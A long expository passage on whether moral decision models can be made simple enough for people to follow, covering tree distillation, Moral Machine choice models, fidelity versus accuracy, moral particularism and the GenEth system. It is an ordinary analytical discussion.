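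Training adjusts the network's parameters in whatever direction lowers the total, but the number of questions changes in jumps, so it can't be used to find that direction. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second neural network, whose estimate changes smoothly, to predict the average number of questions from the first network's parameters. They retrain the second network as the first one changes. This roughly doubles the training time.

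The resulting networks agreed with their trees on about 85–90% of test cases. The reason to keep a network when there is a readable tree is that the networks predicted much better than simple decision trees trained on the same tasks. But the decisions still come from the network, so in 100 kidney allocations with this level of agreement, 10 to 15 would go to a different patient from the one a person following the tree would name. The tree doesn't show which allocations those are, and if one of them goes wrong, it doesn't help anyone find out why.

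### Exact copies of many trees

A tree ensemble is one kind of opaque model that can be copied exactly without any multiplication. It consists of many decision trees, often hundreds, that vote on each case. Each tree is easy to read, but nobody can follow the vote by reading them all. Every test in a tree compares one input with a threshold, so together the thresholds divide the possible cases into boxes, and each tree gives the same vote for every case in a box. A single tree with enough of these tests to identify a case's box, or at least the winning side of the vote, gives the ensemble's answer on every possible input. This copy is called a "born-again tree", and its fidelity is 1 whatever cases the engineer samples.

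Finding an exact tree can take a great deal of computation. Nine thresholds on each input give 100 boxes for two inputs and ten billion for ten. To find the smallest exact tree, a program may also have to consider the larger blocks that adjacent boxes form, which number 3,025 for two inputs and about $2.5\times10^{17}$ for ten. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, include compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the tasks that optimisation methods can address. They warn that many problems in this area are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. They add that leading solvers for one common class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. Even with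 faster solvers, the smallest exact tree may be far too large for a person to follow, and any pruning brings the sampling problem back.

### A visible switch between two policies

An engineer can build a system in which people can follow only the top-level choice, instead of copying the whole model. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) did this with the video game Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. The player earns points by eating dots and, for a short time after eating a capsule, can eat ghosts for a bonus. The researchers made a rule against eating ghosts, as a stand-in for a social or moral norm, and conveyed it to the agent only through examples.

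The agent contains two policies. The reward-seeking policy learned from the game's points and averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. The ethical policy learned to avoid eating ghosts from 100 demonstrations, generated by a program that made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. It averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. At every step, an orchestrator chooses which policy makes the move. Its only input is the distance to the nearest edible ghost, and it learned from a mixture of the two goals, where $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the norm against eating ghosts.

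For moderate $\lambda$, the orchestrator learned to use the ethical policy while any ghost is edible and the reward-seeking policy otherwise. This rule is easy to remember, and it makes sense because the agent can break the norm only when there is a ghost to eat. A person can predict every switch, and the screen can show which policy is in control.

A person cannot tell from the switch how close the agent is to behaving quite differently. With $\lambda$ at 0.215 or below, the agent ate many ghosts, and from 0.22 upwards it ate almost none. The person also cannot tell which move either policy will make, and Noothigattu and colleagues grant that the policies may not be directly interpretable. A hospital that told Boris "the fairness module decided your case" would give him about as much information.

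The ethical policy also has its own trade-off between eating ghosts and losing the game. The reward function that the researchers recovered from the demonstrations gives eating a ghost a weight of about −0.97 and losing the game a weight of about −0.23, so eating one ghost is penalized about as heavily as losing four games. Nobody chose this ratio, and a person who watched only the switch would not discover it.

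## How much accuracy does a moral model lose when it is made simple enough to follow?

An engineer who prunes a kidney-allocation model to two clauses will want to know how much accuracy it loses. Some philosophers expect a loss on principle, because they doubt that short rules can capture moral judgement, but anyone with a set of recorded verdicts can also measure it. Neither accuracy (agreement with people's verdicts) nor fidelity (agreement with the original model) measures moral correctness, meaning whether the patient the model picks ought to get the kidney.

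Suppose the people in a survey hold past convictions against a patient, and a network has learned to do the same. If an engineer removes convictions from the simple copy of the network, its accuracy and fidelity will both fall. But anyone who thinks convictions should not affect medical decisions will say the copy's decisions have improved.

### The Moral Machine data

Much of the evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues built to collect opinions about driverless cars. In each dilemma, the player decides whether a car stays in its lane or swerves, and so which of two groups dies. The groups are made up of twenty kinds of character, including girls, old men, female doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally, or there may be no signal. Players in more than 200 countries made roughly forty million decisions.

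The players volunteered, so they may not be typical of the public, and some of their preferences are hard to defend. When a car could either stay on course and hit a criminal who was crossing illegally or swerve and hit a dog, players saved the criminal only 37% of the time. A model therefore scores better on this dilemma if it lets the criminal die.

### Finding what a simple model leaves out

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, studied the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car threatens two groups of pedestrians. They began with choice models, which give each side a value and turn the two values into a probability:

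$$v_{\text{side}}=\sum_i u_i l_i+\sum_m \lambda_m f_m,\qquad P(\text{save left})=\frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}}+e^{v_{\text{right}}}}$$

In the first sum, $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side and $u_i$ is the weight of one such character. In the second, $f_m$ is 1 if moral principle $m$ applies to the side and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_m$ is that principle's strength. The "Utilitarian" model uses only the first sum. The "Deontological" model uses only the second, with two principles: a side loses value if the car has to swerve to save it, and also if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The "Hybrid" model uses both sums and has 22 weights.

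For comparison, they trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters on the same decisions. Its 42 inputs were the counts of the twenty characters on each side, the position of the car and the state of the signal. The choice models predicted people better than the network when data was scarce, but the network did better with enough data. In Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier analysis of about 12.5 million decisions, the network did better only with more than about 100,000 decisions. A hospital that has collected a few thousand verdicts might therefore lose no accuracy by choosing a simple model.

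The network was more accurate than the simple model, so people were following some pattern that the simple model had missed. An obvious way to look for it is to list the dilemmas in which the simple model's predictions are furthest from people's choices. The dilemma at the top of that list had a car heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 players who saw it, 99.4% let the humans die, whereas the Hybrid model predicted 11.5%. But in 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% of players let the humans die, so the model was probably right and the recorded figure wrong. Sampling error with 649 players is about 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain the discrepancy. The software may have recorded the answers wrongly, or one visitor may have answered hundreds of times. Whatever the cause, adding a feature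 to explain this result would have made the model worse.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of with the data. Let $f(x)$ be the true pattern of people's choices, $g(x)$ the simple model and $y=f(x)+\epsilon$ the recorded data, where the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared difference between the data and the simple model is

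$$E[(y-g)^2]=E[(f-g)^2]+\sigma^2.$$

The modeller wants to find where $f$ and $g$ differ, but the noise gets in the way. With a network $\hat f$ in place of the data, the difference is

$$E[(\hat f-g)^2]=E[(f-g)^2]+E[2(f-g)(\hat f-f)+(\hat f-f)^2].$$

The network is the better guide if the last term, which comes from the network's own mistakes, is smaller than $\sigma^2$. More training data reduces the network's mistakes but not the noise in each answer. It also makes a list of the largest differences less useful, because with more dilemmas, more of the largest differences will be due to chance. Nobody can check the inequality directly because $f$ is unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues took the network's better predictions as a sign that they had enough data. The method can only uncover patterns that the network has learned.

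The choice model's largest differences from the network were easy to interpret. Many involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one example from the earlier analysis, a car heading for a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally could hit a cat instead. Players saved the woman 77.9% of the time and the network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted 41.1%.

Some made-up weights show how this happens. A pregnant woman is worth 0.95 and a cat 0.1, with penalties of 0.3 for swerving and 0.9 for crossing illegally. If the woman is crossing illegally and the car must swerve to save her, her side is worth $0.95-0.3-0.9=-0.25$ and the cat's side 0.1, so the model saves her with a probability of only 41%. Both penalties are reasonable when the choice is between two groups of people, but together they outweigh the difference in value between a woman and a cat. A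 further principle that adds 1.7 to the human side whenever the choice is between humans and animals raises the probability to 79%.

Agrawal and colleagues added this principle and five other contrasts the game's designers had built into the dilemmas: old and young, more and fewer, fat and fit, male and female, high and low status. They then refitted the weights to people's choices, compared the new model with the network and repeated the process. In the second round they found that the new principle went wrong when the only humans were criminals, so they added a separate term for those dilemmas. Later rounds combined the contrasts with crossing and swerving.

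| Model | What it takes into account | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | swerving and illegal crossing | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | a weight for each of twenty characters | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | all of the above | 75.6% |
| Round 1 | six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| Round 2 | more contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Round 3 | contrasts combined with crossing or swerving | 76.4% |
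| Round 4 | contrasts combined with both | 76.8% |
| Neural network | whatever it learned from its 42 inputs | 76.8% |
| Lookup table | the most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

A modeller who keeps adding features will eventually fit some accidents of the data, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on new participants, using preregistered predictions. The finding about criminals held up clearly. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, participants chose to save a homeless man over a dog 88% of the time, but a criminal over a dog only 65%. The other two findings, about children who cross illegally and people who cross without a signal, held up with one or two exceptions.

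### The price of fewer weights

By round 4 the simple model has caught up with the network, but it has grown from 22 weights to 211. At ten seconds each, a person could work through all of them in about 35 minutes, and most don't apply to any given dilemma, so the model passes the test of step-by-step simulation. It would almost certainly fail the test of simulation after study, since hardly anyone could memorise 211 weights in an afternoon.

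The amount of accuracy lost depends on which kind of simulation one wants. A model that a person can simulate step by step loses none, to the nearest tenth of a point. A model with 22 weights, which a determined person might memorize, loses 1.2 points. Rules that fit into a sentence lose far more. In the earlier analysis, a model that gave every character the same weight, whether girl or cat, reached 57.1% accuracy, and a model with one weight for all humans and another for all animals reached 63.0%. The network reached 77.4% on the same data.

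The choice of features matters more than their number. Adding two principles to the twenty character weights raised accuracy by 3.7 points, while the next 189 weights added 1.2. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method that starts with every combination of two or three inputs, 1,562 features in all, and repeatedly discards those that don't clearly matter. It ended with 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below the round 1 model, which has 28 features. No combination of three inputs can express "all the characters on one side are human and all those on the other are animals", but a person can see this pattern at once after looking at a few of the dilemmas.

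The extra weights also make the model harder to read. In the final version, an old man takes priority over a dog because a separate term adds 1.034 to the human side when humans face animals. But the character weights are 0.333 for a dog and 0.271 for an old man, so someone who looked only at those would think the dog took priority. As Lipton warned of linear models, a person can work through the whole sum correctly and still misunderstand what any one weight means.

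Agrawal and colleagues report how well the simple model matches people, but not how often it gives the same answer as the network. Equal accuracy guarantees little agreement, since two models that each got 23.2% of verdicts wrong, but never the same ones, would disagree on 46.4%. The real figure must be far lower, given how the modellers built the simple model, but some disagreement remains. The largest gap between the two models' predictions fell from about 43 percentage points before the first round to about 28 after the last. In each of the five dilemmas with the largest remaining gaps, the two models still give opposite verdicts, and most players agreed with the network.

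### A small transformer and a weighted sum

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, report a figure for fidelity that they calculated for another purpose. They trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in chatbots, on Moral Machine decisions from players who had also filled out a survey. The network's input is the number of characters of each type on each side. It has about 104,000 parameters and was 77.1% accurate. Accuracy ranged only from 76.5% to 77.5% across four sizes of network, so the researchers kept one of the smaller versions, which was easier to analyse.

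This accuracy is close to that of the much smaller network of Agrawal and colleagues, although the two teams selected different decisions, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Goel and colleagues conclude that transparency and predictive ability are compatible. Their conclusion is reasonable if transparency means that researchers can take a network apart and study it. But their network is not simulatable, because a person would need 12 days to work through one of its decisions.

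They also derived a much simpler model from the network. They asked it to compare characters in pairs and from its answers worked out a weight for each, with a man set at 1. The simple model multiplies the number of each character by its weight, adds up each side and chooses the side with the larger total. On 350,000 test cases, this weighted sum and the network made the same choice 92.1% of the time. The sum favours one side in 77.7% of cases, so always naming that side would match it 77.7% of the time. With the correction for the base rate, the agreement is

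$$\frac{0.921-0.777}{1-0.777}=\frac{0.144}{0.223}\approx 0.65.$$

The correction should use the base rate of the network's own answers, which Goel and colleagues do not give. Since the network and the sum differ in only 7.9% of cases, the network must favour the same side in between 69.8% and 85.6% of all cases. The corrected figure is therefore between 0.45 and 0.74. A person using a short list of weights would do a good deal better than someone who always names the same side, but would still name the wrong group in about 79 of every 1,000 dilemmas.

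Goel and colleagues report the figure as part of an experiment in circuit probing, not as a test of simulatability. Circuit probing searches for the units in a network that compute a particular quantity, then switches them off to see if the network's behaviour changes. Here the quantity was the weighted sum. They could read it from 45 of the 256 units in one part of the network, but switching those units off lowered the sum's agreement with the network only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Nobody adjusted the weights to maximise this agreement, so a better list of weights may well exist. They also had no human participants do the sums.

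### When people disagree

In the table of models above, even the lookup table reaches only 80.4%. It gives the most common answer to each dilemma, and no policy can do better than that, because different players answered the same dilemma differently and a policy has to give one answer. If a share $p_i$ of people choose the first option in case $i$, the highest possible accuracy over $n$ equally common cases is

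$$A_{\max}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i).$$

The 80.4% figure is slightly inflated because Agrawal and colleagues computed it on the same answers that the table had stored, so a dilemma that only one player had seen would count as a perfect prediction. If we take the figure at face value and assume that a coin toss gets 50%, the most a model can improve on chance is 30.4 percentage points. The Hybrid model gains 25.6 of those points and the network gains 26.8.

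The cap matters even more in single cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney. In one pair, the first patient was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited 5 years. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited 3. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time and the second 47.1%. A policy that always picks the first patient is therefore 52.9% accurate on this pair, and giving every such kidney to the second patient instead would lower its accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points.

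A copy can be almost as accurate as the original while making quite different decisions. Suppose that the two disagree in 7.9% of cases, as the weighted sum and the transformer do, and that people split 60 to 40 in those cases, with the original always on the side of the majority. The copy's accuracy is then lower by only $0.079\times(0.60-0.40)$, or about 1.6 percentage points. If people split evenly, the two are equally accurate. A simple copy is most likely to depart from the original on close calls, where people also disagree most, so we should expect even a copy with mediocre fidelity to lose little accuracy.

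Fitting a separate model to each person would raise the cap a great deal but not remove it, because people also disagree with themselves. Boerstler and colleagues found that, over up to ten sessions, participants departed from their own usual answer to controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time. For the pair just described, the average participant gave their more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. If these participants are typical, models fitted to individuals could reach about 86% on this pair, against 52.9% for a single policy. Most of the cap comes from differences between people, and a smaller part comes from each person's inconsistency.

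Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 participants, who each took part in at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The models' error rate was 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

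Only some of this inconsistency is noise. Some participants came to use fewer features as the sessions went on, so a simpler model might fit their later answers better than their earlier ones. Others seem to have changed their minds at random, perhaps because they were tired. A model-builder should account for changes that come from further thought and ignore those that come from tiredness, but it may be impossible to distinguish them from the choices alone.

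### Simple models of the wrong shape

Interviews about kidney allocation suggest that a formula that predicts someone's choices badly may be complicated enough but have the wrong form. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 members of the American public to choose between patients and explain their reasons. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers, for example by caring whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Some ignored features to make the decision easier, and some gave each patient points for favourable attributes. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

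Someone might count having children as worth five years of life, however many children there are. A linear model has to give each child the same value, perhaps two years. If one patient has four children and would gain 10 years, and another has one child and would gain 13, the person chooses the second, because both have children and the second gains more. The linear model scores the first patient $10+8=18$ and the second $13+2=15$, so it selects the first. The person's own rule is more accurate here and at least as easy to follow.

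The interviews also show that a set of choices leaves out how people made them. Two people may both pick the second patient, one because she would gain more years and the other because she leads on more features. A model fitted to these choices can match both people without recording that they would disagree about the next pair. With only 20 interviews, the proportions are rough, but the variety of methods is unlikely to be an accident of who took part.

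Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, build models that can take this form. The first stage edits each feature, for instance by turning the number of dependants into "none" or "some", shrinking the difference between large values, or dropping the feature. The second stage combines the edited features by counting how many favour each patient, following the most important one on which the patients differ, or adding up weighted values. The program learns the editing rules from one person's choices. A neural network might also learn a person's threshold, but nobody could read it off the network's weights.

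Cousins and colleagues report that on kidney decisions their models match or exceed the accuracy of earlier ones. But their models also can't reproduce some patterns of choice, because they are derived from assumptions about how sensible choices relate to one another. One assumption is that the probabilities of choosing Clara over Boris and Boris over Anna determine the probability of choosing Clara over Anna. The two-clause kidney rule violates this assumption, since it selects Clara over Boris and Boris over Anna, but Anna over Clara. If anyone decides by such a rule, a model that makes this assumption can't reproduce all of their choices, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

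### Is there always a simple model that does as well?

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. She observes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past convictions. She reasons that a finite set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the best possible accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She therefore recommends looking for a simple model when the decisions are important, instead of explaining an opaque one after the fact.

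Agrawal and colleagues cite Rudin's argument and take their own results to support it, which they partly do. A weighted sum matched their network, though it needed 211 weights. But noise in the data made the match easier. When people split almost evenly over a dilemma, a model loses little accuracy by predicting the minority answer, so many more models come close to the best score than would if everyone agreed. Some of those models are simple, but they may give different answers in the cases that people find hardest.

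The argument also depends on the inputs being labeled already. In the Moral Machine, the model receives a description such as "two doctors and a dog on the left". A real car would have a camera image, and no short formula turns a million pixels into "doctor". A simple moral policy can then cover only the last step, the choice made from the labels. A simple kidney rule has the same limit if it relies on an opaque estimate of the years each patient would gain.

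Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic about simple models in health economics, which studies choices such as how to allocate organs. In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, they reviewed 277 studies and concluded that standard choice models neglect important features of moral decisions, such as emotions and a sense of duty, and that machine learning predicts better. However, they did not restrict the machine-learning studies to moral decisions, so the finding about prediction may not apply to them. They recommend combining the two approaches, much as Agrawal and colleagues did.

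Simple models lose much more in some tasks outside ethics. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied neural networks that control simulated machines into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the end points that each specify an action. On two of the harder tasks, making a simulated body run or walk, the trees got only about 56% and 46% of the network's reward, even before pruning. On an easy task, balancing a pole on a cart, the tree did no worse when pruned to six leaves.

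Their pruning method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each branch, removes the least-used ones and checks that the average reward hasn't fallen too far. These are some of the stages for a task in which a spacecraft has to land:

| Leaves | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 63.9% |

In most of the tasks, the reward changes little at first as the tree shrinks, then drops sharply. But on the landing task, a tree with 32 leaves did better than one with 126. Cutting away branches that fitted accidents of the training data can improve a tree, but some of this variation is probably chance, since the standard deviations of the rewards were about 90 to 160 points when the full tree averaged 236. Ringer and Tokic also point out that the number of leaves is only a stand-in for how easily people can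 read a tree, and they didn't test any readers.

These percentages don't apply to moral policies, because reward in a control task measures neither fidelity nor agreement with anyone's verdicts. But the same pruning method could remove a branch like the kidney model's exception for very long waits. The program would rarely use that branch, so removing it would have little effect on average reward or average accuracy, and a check on either would allow the cut.

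Rudin proposes replacing the opaque model with a simple one, so how often the two agree doesn't matter to her. A hospital that adopts a simple model with the same accuracy can tell every patient exactly how it decided. If the hospital keeps using the opaque model and only publishes the simple one, equal accuracy doesn't assure Boris that the published model explains his result. The simple model may give him the kidney when the opaque model gives it to Anna, and people may be so evenly divided between the two patients that this disagreement doesn't affect either model's accuracy score.

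## Can moral judgement be written as rules short enough to follow?

On the Moral Machine dilemmas, a model with 22 weights came within 1.2 points of a neural network, so short rules can evidently match much of people's moral judgement. Some philosophers deny that rules of any length could match all of it. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. In his view, whatever the rules, a case would eventually come up in which a virtuous person could see that applying them was wrong. The idea goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part".

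Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism offers an explanation of why rules don't cover every case. In its strongest form, it is the view that there are no defensible moral principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Dancy bases particularism on the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

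Holism goes further than the point that one reason can outweigh another. If something looks red to you, you normally have some reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance gives you a reason to believe it is blue and no reason to believe it is red.

Moral principles can be absolute or contributory. One justified broken promise is enough to refute an absolute principle such as "breaking a promise is always wrong". It doesn't refute the contributory principle, which is only that breaking a promise counts against an act. If holism is true of moral reasons, contributory principles have exceptions too.

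A weight in a linear model works like a contributory principle, because it adds the same amount in every case. Suppose a long wait counts in favour of a kidney patient, but counts against them if they waited so long because they turned down several good kidneys. No single weight can represent both effects, but a decision tree can if it splits on refusals first. Holism is therefore a problem for weighted sums, but it does not rule out a set of rules.

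It could make the rules long. If any combination of ten other yes-or-no facts might change what a long wait contributes, the tree may need 1,024 branches, and with twenty such facts it may need 1,048,576. That number is still finite, so a large enough table would codify any policy that depends only on those twenty facts. Anyone who thinks that no set of rules could work must hold that the list of relevant facts is endless. Some particularists do seem to think this. Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007) describes them as denying that anyone can spell out in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason.

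A program is different because it has a fixed list of inputs and a finite amount of code, so its moral policy is already codified, even if nobody can read it. The arguments of McDowell and Dancy therefore can't show that a copy of the program must fail. At most, they show that the program will sometimes depart from good judgement, and that a perfect copy will do so in the same cases. They do give some reason to expect that the copy will be long. If people's verdicts depend on many features that change one another's effects, a network that predicts those verdicts well has probably learned many of these interactions, and a short copy will leave most of them out.

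Particularists can still find a use for a short copy. Dancy accepts that people learn from experience, and Smith (2006) notes in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* that Dancy lets a principle serve as a "reminder" of the importance a feature can have. A particularist on a hospital's ethics board might read the kidney rule as advice to look at expected gain and waiting time, but would not expect to get the right decision by applying it.

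### A pattern that people can learn

The best-known reply to particularism starts from how people learn moral words. A child hears people call a limited number of acts right or wrong, then applies the words to new acts mostly as other people do. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that could be described without moral words. They conclude that right acts must share such a pattern and that the child must have learned it.

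A broken promise illustrates how moral judgements depend on descriptive facts. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. They learn that it saved a life and decide it was right. Then they learn that many more people died as a result, and they return to their first verdict. A decision tree with three questions could reproduce these judgements, including the exception and the exception to it.

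In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), P. S.-H. Tsu defends the opposite view, that the acts a moral word applies to may have no natural feature in common. Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have no compelling argument against this view, and that particularism remains tenable.

Particularists and their opponents usually accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So in principle, one could describe every possible situation in full and write the correct verdict next to it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides generally agree such a list is not a moral principle, because it is enormously long, contains irrelevant detail and explains nothing. For the same reasons, it wouldn't help a person reproduce a moral decision.

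Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that people learn a more compact pattern, people may be unable to write it down. People learn to recognise a friend's face from a limited number of meetings, so they must pick up on some pattern in it, but hardly anyone could state a rule that would let a stranger recognise it. The argument from learning shows at most that the pattern fits in a human brain, and a pattern that takes up a fair part of a brain is far too large for a person to work through with pencil and paper.

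*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a neural network that Marcello Guarini trained on example cases to classify killing or allowing someone to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on the motives and consequences. Guarini (2006) concluded that a system could classify some cases without consulting explicit principles, but that principles best explain how cases are reclassified, as when someone changes their mind about a verdict.

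An engineer could look for unwritten principles in such a network by changing "kills" to "allows to die", keeping the motive and consequences fixed, and seeing which way the output moves. If it moves towards "acceptable" for every combination of motive and consequence, the network follows a contributory principle against killing. If it sometimes moves the other way, the effect of killing on the network's judgement varies from case to case, as Dancy thinks the effects of features do in morality. If the network has only a few yes-or-no inputs, a computer could check every combination.

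Other opponents of particularism defend principles that allow for exceptions. *Principled Ethics* (Ridge and McKeever, 2006) defends "generalism as a regulative ideal", roughly the view that people should aim to understand morality through principles. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of the main types of principle Ridge and McKeever favour is the "default principle", which contains a hedge. A simple hedged principle is "Other things equal, lying is wrong".

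A hedge protects a principle from counterexamples, but it also makes the principle impossible to simulate. Suppose the kidney rule read "choose the patient with the larger gain, unless something else about the case matters more". Two doctors could both follow this rule and give the kidney to different patients. A program's exceptions must be specified, and a person needs the whole list to reproduce its output. A generalist can therefore defend moral principles against Dancy without giving anyone reason to expect that a short set of rules could reproduce moral judgements.

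### GenEth: learning a principle from pairs of actions

Anderson and Anderson look for moral principles only in narrow domains where ethicists reach a consensus, because they think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Their program, GenEth, derives a principle from an ethicist's verdicts in one such domain, such as when a car should take control from its driver.

1. The ethicist names the features that matter, and GenEth turns each into a duty. In the driving domain there are five: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.
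2. Each action gets an integer for each duty, from 2 (satisfies it strongly) to −2 (violates it strongly).
3. The ethicist judges which of two actions is preferable. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, which gives a positive example. The same subtraction the other way round gives a negative example.
4. GenEth searches for a principle that covers every positive example and no negative one. It uses inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples.

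The principle is a list of alternative clauses, each of which sets minimum values for some of the differences. An action is preferable to another if it satisfies at least one clause.

The first two driving cases show how the list grows. In the first, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver in control. The differences for collisions, lane and autonomy are (0, 0, 2), and the negative example is (0, 0, −2). GenEth starts with minimum values of (−2, −2, −2), which let everything pass, and raises them until the negative example fails. It only has to raise the minimum for autonomy to −1.

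In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. The differences are (0, 2, −2). This positive example fails the minimum for autonomy, so GenEth adds a second clause requiring an advantage of at least 1 in staying in lane. It also tightens the first clause to exclude the new negative example.

If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores, GenEth treats this as a sign that a feature is missing or the scale is too coarse, and the ethicist has to add the feature or refine the scale. This is a sensible way to find out what matters, but it assumes that such a fix always exists. A particularist would expect the list of features to keep growing as more cases come in.

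After six cases, the driving principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if its scores differ from the other's in any of these ways:

1. staying in lane: at least 1
2. preventing collisions: at least 1
3. preventing imminent harm: at least 1
4. keeping to the speed limit: at least 1, and preventing imminent harm: at least −1
5. staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm: each at least −1

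### Working the principle by hand

In one of the six cases, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

| Duty | Car takes control | Driver stays in control | Difference in favour of the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prevent imminent harm | −1 | 1 | 2 |

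Leaving the driver in control satisfies clause 3, because the difference for harm is 2. A person also has to check the opposite preference, for taking control, with all the signs reversed. Clause 4 comes closest to supporting it, since taking control is better by 2 on the speed limit, but it is worse by 2 on harm and the clause allows only 1. No other clause applies, so the driver stays in control.

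This takes five subtractions and at most 18 comparisons, which is just under four minutes at ten seconds a step. Most people could probably also memorise the five clauses in an afternoon, so the principle should pass both kinds of simulation.

Working a few more cases by hand exposes flaws. In one such case, the driver is about to scrape an empty parked car at walking pace, and the automatic system could prevent it. Taking control scores 1 for collisions and −1 for autonomy, leaving the driver in control scores −1 and 1, and both score 0 on everything else. Taking control is better by 2 on collisions, so it satisfies clause 2. But leaving the driver in control satisfies clause 5, which sets no minimum for collisions, so each action is rated preferable to the other. The six training cases don't exclude this result, because in the only one where taking control reduces a collision, it also protects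 people from harm.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) stipulates that neither action is ethically preferable in such a case, but the car still has to take one of them. These clauses overlap, even though Anderson and Anderson prefer their method to extracting rules from an opaque model partly because extracted rules may overlap or leave gaps.

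Clause 4 has a different problem, which is that it requires a difference of only 1. The only driver the ethicist judged to be speeding without an excuse was "greatly exceeding" the limit, which gave a difference of 4. If driving slightly too fast scores −1 and slowing the car down scores 1, the car will take control from anyone slightly over the limit. The ethicist may or may not want that. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are too few to cover all the behaviour expected of such a system, but anyone who can work through the principle can find further cases to ask the ethicist about.

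Five ethicists answered 28 dilemmas from four domains to test GenEth's principles, and 123 of their 140 answers, about 88%, agreed with the system. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, 95 of 112 answers agreed, or about 85%. About 60% of the dilemmas were also training cases, which makes the result less impressive. Still, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every dilemma. They disagreed most about whether a health care worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The test measured accuracy and did not require anyone to work out the system's answers from its clauses.

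### Who assigns the scores?

The kidney rule needs an estimate of expected gain from elsewhere, and GenEth's principle also needs its integers supplied. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) reviewed several such systems, including GenEth. They found that the case studies either interpreted the situation in very simple ways or relied on an outside source to provide the information in a suitable form.

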